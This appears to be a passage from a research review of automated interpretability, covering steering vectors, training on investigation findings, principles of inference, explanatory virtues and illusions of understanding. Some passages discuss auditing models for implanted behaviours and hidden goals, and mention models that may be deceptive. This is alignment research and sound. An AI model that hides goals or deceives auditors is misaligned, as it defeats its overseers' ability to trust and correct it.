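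Steering can also work without a dictionary. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues computed steering directions from the difference in activity between pairs of prompts. One type, based on prompts that tend to produce confessions, was one of the two strongest internal tools and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Another, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agents then wasted time investigating.

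Probes and prompt pairs have an advantage over dictionaries in these tests because researchers build them for the task. A dictionary may be more useful when there are no labelled examples and nobody knows what to look for, but it is harder to test in that situation.

### Training models on collected findings

Large collections can also serve as training data. CHIVE ran 28,330 investigations of the small model Qwen3-8B for about $26,000. Each recorded the results of several prompt edits and a written explanation of the model's behaviour. These findings concern how the model responds to prompts, not its internal parts.

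Karvonen and colleagues used the results to train Qwen to predict whether an edit would change its own answer. They then tested it on a task that was not in the training data. After a user stated an opinion, Qwen judged whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, then said whether it would have answered differently without that opinion. Before training, it always said yes, which was right half the time. After training, it was right about 87% of the time, compared with about 78% for Opus 4.8 without special training. But on exam questions with planted hints, the trained Qwen was right about 65% of the time and Opus about 83%.

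The measured results were more useful than the explanations. When the researchers trained Qwen on the written explanations instead, it did not improve on the tests with hints and opinions, but a much larger Qwen model improved from 59% to 68%. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because they included confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

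A Llama model trained on the findings about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did after the same training, so Qwen's success did not depend on special access to its own workings. The findings let Llama predict cases that the investigations had not covered, which is more than most feature labels have achieved. On new claims from the same pipeline, however, the trained models did only about as well as the simpler method of having Opus read the conversation.

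### The debate over practical value

Orgad and colleagues (2026) argue that few mechanistic findings have led to concrete improvements in performance, and that the field lacks ways to judge findings by what people can do with them. Aghzal and colleagues cite this argument and count usefulness as part of what it means to explain a model. The comparisons above mostly support the argument. PISCES is the strongest exception, because its edits hold up better under retraining than edits made by the methods it was tested against.

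One reply is that usefulness and understanding are different aims. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which focuses on practical safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms. A correct account of one attention head may have no immediate use, and the web agent's probe was useful without fully explaining the error. The reply is reasonable, but it applies only to findings that add to understanding. A label that improves neither prediction nor control needs some other evidence in its favour.

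One use for a large collection of findings would be to discover general rules about how models work. A possible example of such a rule is that narrow extra training leaves readable traces in a model's activity, but Minder and colleagues found this by comparing activity before and after training, not by reading through a catalogue of labels. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an agent with access to these differences identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. They also cite a 2026 paper by Kempf and colleagues whose title states that simple language-model baselines are competitive at comparing models.

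## What separates a catalogue from cumulative knowledge?

A collection of labels that does little to help researchers predict or control a model today may still be useful groundwork for later research. Researchers disagree about how much groundwork is enough. Some would label as much of a model as possible and correct the details later. Others want stricter inference, better standards for explanations or a mathematical theory of training before they call the results knowledge.

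### Coverage as infrastructure

If a label only has to tell a researcher where to look, it can often be wrong and still save a lot of work. In the toxin example, only 8% of the search results were right, so a researcher would check about 12 labels to find each real toxin feature. Without labels, the researcher would have to check about 10,000 features.

Other sciences also began by collecting. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) quotes a remark that every science starts with someone "just cataloguing rocks". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the search for a mechanism usually begins with a description of the phenomena to be explained, although the phenomena it refers to are a model's behaviour, not its features.

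Theorists have already used some of what interpretability researchers collected. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Several groups have tried to explain mathematically why training produces them. But researchers found induction heads by studying a mechanism in detail, so the example is weak evidence that millions of short labels are valuable.

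Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that description comes first but object to stopping there. They compare counting and sorting all of a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. The comparison may even make the labels look better than they are, because another biologist can find the same beetles, while many features do not reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary.

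Labels that guide later research contribute to cumulative knowledge only if researchers use their results to update the labels. If a researcher checks 12 toxin labels and finds that 11 are wrong but does not correct them, the next researcher will have to check the same labels again.

### Five principles of inference

Hu and colleagues think that findings fail to accumulate when researchers draw conclusions that their kind of evidence can't support. They propose five principles, most of which they illustrate with experiments on brains:

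- **Explanatory object.** Researchers should treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron or a feature, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, the joint activity of many neurons still carries information about a task after experimenters exclude the individually selective ones.
- **Use.** A system may contain information that it doesn't use. Experimenters can read the category of a seen object from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.
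- **Causal role.** An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recover, because the sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream.
- **Organisation.** Researchers should find out how the parts depend on one another.
- **Invariance.** They should test which parts of the account survive a change of conditions.

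One example of organisation comes from mice, which have a motor area on each side of the brain that is active as they prepare to move. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. Each side can therefore hold the plan and restore the other. A similar test revealed the backup attention heads in Llama 3 8B.

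Neuroscientists took decades to reach these distinctions. Early researchers found single cells that responded to faces or to bars at a certain angle, and some proposed that such cells explained how the brain represents objects. Later researchers studied the information that many cells carry together, then how the cells' activity changes over time and how other brain areas use it. Studies of lesions and electrical stimulation confirmed that face-selective regions contribute to recognising faces, but did not show what those regions compute. Hu and colleagues see the same progression in research on vision networks, where researchers first found units that detect objects and later found that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance.

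This history also supports the coverage position, since nobody could have stimulated the face regions without first finding the cells. It doesn't show that following the principles speeds up progress, because Hu and colleagues drew those principles from the history afterwards.

Cost is another difficulty. HyVE costs 21 cents per component with Gemini, so one short investigation of each of the 34 million features in Anthropic's dictionary would cost about $7 million. Most of that would go toward investigating causal role alone. Anyone applying all five principles has to choose a few features, probably by their labels.

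### From a file-handling label to a mechanism

Suppose a pipeline gives a feature the label "fires on code about file input and output". Hu and colleagues warn that every result depends on how researchers measure it, so researchers should first check that the label doesn't merely reflect the test texts. The texts where the feature is expected not to fire should include code that opens a network connection and ordinary prose about opening a file. The agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando already writes contrasting texts of this kind.

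The feature may still be the wrong unit. A larger dictionary might have separate features for reading and writing, or the information might be spread over many neurons. A researcher could train a classifier to recognise file-handling code from all of a layer's activity, then train another after removing this feature. If the second does as well as the first, the model holds the same information elsewhere. An agent that writes code could run this comparison, but labelling agents usually receive a feature and assume it is worth explaining.

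The researcher could test whether the model uses the feature by giving it a program that contains the line f = open("log.txt"). The model might predict f.read() or f.close(). If the model uses the feature to make these predictions, suppressing the feature should make them less likely, and suppressing other equally active features should not. Agents with access to a model's activity can also run this test.

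A feature's causal role is harder to determine. The feature might mark that a file is currently open, or it might make all file-related words more likely. These accounts lead to different predictions for a program that has already closed its file. Suppose the researcher copies the feature's activity from just before f.close() to just after it. If the feature marks an open file, the model should become more likely to close the file a second time, and words such as "path" and "directory" should be largely unaffected. If the feature promotes all file-related words, those words should become more likely too. HyVE designs tests of this kind for components, but a weak test can fail to rule out either account.

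Explaining the organisation would require identifying what activates the feature and what responds to it. Perhaps an earlier feature detects the call to open, and a later attention head uses the open-file mark to find the name f. If so, blocking the link from the feature to that head should stop the model from naming the right file, while the feature's other effects continue. The agents in Circuit Oracle can follow such links through an attribution graph. But the graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it would not show why the head attends to f, and an agent would need further interventions to find out.

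To test invariance, the researcher would try other programming languages, then a second dictionary and another model. An agent can easily change the language, but a new dictionary requires a training run, and neither HyVE nor Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent retrained anything to check whether its finding recurred.

Suppose the single feature disappears in the second dictionary, but the model still keeps track of which files are open and uses this to predict when to close them. Unlike the original label, this restated finding lets us predict what the model will do with a program that opens two files and closes one. It also suggests an experiment on database connections, which programs open and close in much the same way.

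### Simplicity, unification and falsifiability

Good experiments can still leave more than one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two studies that gave seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of explanatory virtues, properties that they believe make an explanation more likely to be true, drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

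Two of the requirements apply to any explanation in the field: it must make predictions that could turn out false, and it must describe causes inside the model. Other virtues help to rank the explanations that remain. One of them, co-explanation, measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than one at a time:

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ∏ P(xᵢ | E) ]

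Here E is the explanation and x₁ to xₙ are the observations. Suppose two heads each fire on half of all prompts, and on one prompt both fire. Under separate labels for the two heads, the probability of this outcome is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Under an explanation on which both heads respond to the same earlier signal, and so always fire together, it is 1/2. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2, so the shared explanation scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The separate labels score zero, as does any catalogue in which no entry bears on another, however long and accurate it is.

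An explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that small edits make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a local maximum of

hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. The label "words that start with L" fails for "lion" if that word has a feature of its own. A researcher can add "except lion", then add the next exception, and fit any data this way. Each addition improves the fit but makes the label more complex.

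Different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Counting active features, a dictionary with one feature for all the days of the week is no simpler than a dictionary with seven, because only one feature fires on "Tuesday" in either case. Description length also counts the information needed to identify which feature fired. If all features were equally common, this would take 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 features and about 25 bits in one of 34 million, so the larger dictionary needs a better reconstruction to offset the extra bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that this measure avoided unwanted feature splitting in earlier work by Ayonrinde and others.

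They rate both sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis as poor at unification and at finding general laws. These ratings are their own judgements, but they fit how people usually apply these methods, to one dictionary or one task at a time.

Compact proofs do better on their list. In this method, the researcher uses an explanation to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy, and a better explanation gives a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof. If the letter-counting model receives sequences of ten tokens drawn from four letters, a researcher with no explanation would have to run all 1,048,576 sequences. Knowing that the model marks each x and averages the marks equally reduces the final output to 11 cases, one for each possible number of x's, though the researcher must also prove a limit on how far the real model departs from this description. The false claim that the head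 gives extra weight to each x would not support the same proof. Researchers don't yet know how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has a single best explanation. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one, and a network may likewise have several good decompositions for different purposes. If so, feature splitting need not be a failure. But findings from different decompositions are harder to combine, as with the conflicting interpretations of neurons in the XOR network.

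### Laws from a theory of learning

Simon and colleagues look for general laws of training. They expect a theory that they call "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that describe how objects move under forces. In their view, interpretability is still "largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgement than on mathematical principles.

One of their examples is a rule relating the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, to the batch size, the number of training examples used for each adjustment. With a simple training method, doubling both and halving the number of steps often leaves the course of training nearly unchanged. Later theorists extended this rule to the adaptive methods that are now common, arguing that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. If the batch size is quadrupled, the learning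 rate should therefore quadruple with the simple method and double with an adaptive one. The rule applies to networks that nobody has trained yet, and later researchers could correct it for new conditions, which is hard to do with a list of labels.

Simon and colleagues hope that such a theory will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology, by explaining why particular mechanisms form. Researchers could also use it to test common assumptions, such as the idea that features correspond to directions or that each feature is active on few inputs.

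The theory is a long way from doing this. Its best-understood cases are far simpler than a language model, and how to formally define "feature" is still an open problem. Simon and colleagues concede that mechanics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. The theory might explain why networks learn to track things that open and close, but someone would still have to find out which activity in a given model tracks whether files are open.

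They are encouraged by evidence that different networks often develop similar internal representations, because laws are more plausible if networks have much in common. But they note recent work in which the apparent convergence depended on how researchers measured similarity. Two networks can also be similar overall without sharing individual features.

### Illusions of understanding

An explanation could meet all of these standards without any person understanding it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that scientists who rely on AI will "produce more but understand less". They cite experiments in which people overestimated their knowledge after searching the internet for explanations. In another study, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves,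 although they had not been given the explanation.

Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions, and each has a likely counterpart in automated interpretability. Under the illusion of explanatory depth, someone who browses a dictionary with a label on every feature may believe they understand how the model works, when they know only what activates its features. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, they would assume that the dictionary covers everything in the model, including computations that autoencoders can't capture. Under the illusion of objectivity, a researcher would treat one explainer's habits of description as a neutral view.

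Their evidence comes from other settings, so it doesn't show how often interpretability researchers make these mistakes. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, also argue that the problem is much older than AI, because scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. They add that models that predict well strengthen the illusion, since successful prediction can look like knowledge of causes. This is a reason to prefer predictions about interventions. Someone could use the file-handling label to predict perfectly when its feature fires and still not know what would happen if the feature were switched off.

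*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a commentary on their essay, accepts that some illusions are inevitable but argues that people can avoid others by thinking carefully for themselves. On this view, language models increase the risk of illusions because they make it easy to skip that thinking.

### Teaching people what a model knows

A language model might also help people understand it. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should explain itself in conversation, as a teacher would. In agentic interpretability, the model keeps track of what a person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the person form a better mental model of it. Despite the name, this differs from the work of interpretability agents.

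Kim and colleagues suggest testing the person instead of the explanation. Suppose a model tends to prefer answers in flowery language. After a conversation about its preferences, the person reads new answers and predicts which ones the model would rate highly. The share of correct predictions measures what the person has learned. Scoring a label is a similar test, but when a language model is the scorer, its success doesn't show that a human reader would also succeed.

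Kim and colleagues consider the objection that a conversation leaves nothing for other researchers to examine. They answer that the model can write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. This would help, but other researchers would still have to test the summary, especially since Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often don't know why they behave as they do. They also consider the method a poor fit for models that may be deceptive, and recommend inspecting the internals directly for high-stakes safety work.

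The best evidence that people can learn from a model's internal activity comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for new concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. They looked for directions in its activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse alternatives. They kept those that carried information absent from grandmasters' games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

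Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and afterwards they seemed better at finding AlphaZero's moves in such positions. In one example, most players would keep attacking the king, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them, so the grandmasters learned from examples rather than labels.

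Four people are a small sample, and the researchers had already removed concepts that another AI system couldn't learn. The study therefore shows that experts may be able to learn some machine knowledge, but it doesn't show how much.

### Knowledge that only machines can survey

The 34 million labels could still count as knowledge even though no person will read them all. Scientists already rely on results they haven't checked and couldn't reproduce. Messeri and Crockett use the term "communities of knowledge" for groups that divide up understanding this way. But in these groups, a person usually understands each part, and others can ask that person when something goes wrong.

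*Agentic-imodels* (2026) presents models designed from the start to be easy for language-model agents to interpret. Models that scored well on tests of this interpretability also tended to be more useful in later tasks, but whether people would find them clear is an open question.

A catalogue that only machines can read in full can still meet most of the conditions for cumulative knowledge. People can look up single entries, estimate the error rate from a sample and test predictions. The Llama model trained on CHIVE's findings about Qwen could predict new cases without anyone having to read those findings.

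The main weakness of such knowledge is that it is hard to correct. If Llama's predictions fail, nobody can identify the finding responsible, because training has blended thousands of findings into its parameters. Researchers could retrain it without a doubtful batch of findings, but they would first need a reason to doubt that batch. Messeri and Crockett expect this problem to grow as scientists combine the outputs of many predictive models, until they may not notice errors at all. A written account of how a model tracks open files is easier to correct, because a failed prediction about two files would show which step to re-examine.

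Some claims are harder to trust because only another machine can assess the evidence. If one agent reports that a model has no hidden goal, and people can't follow its reasoning, they have to trust a second agent to check it. If the second agent had a long record of correct answers to questions that people can verify, that would justify some trust, but less if it makes the same mistakes as the first or might mislead people. Simon and colleagues argue that safety requires some human oversight unless people are willing to let AI systems police themselves, and they give this as a reason for wanting a theory that people can read.
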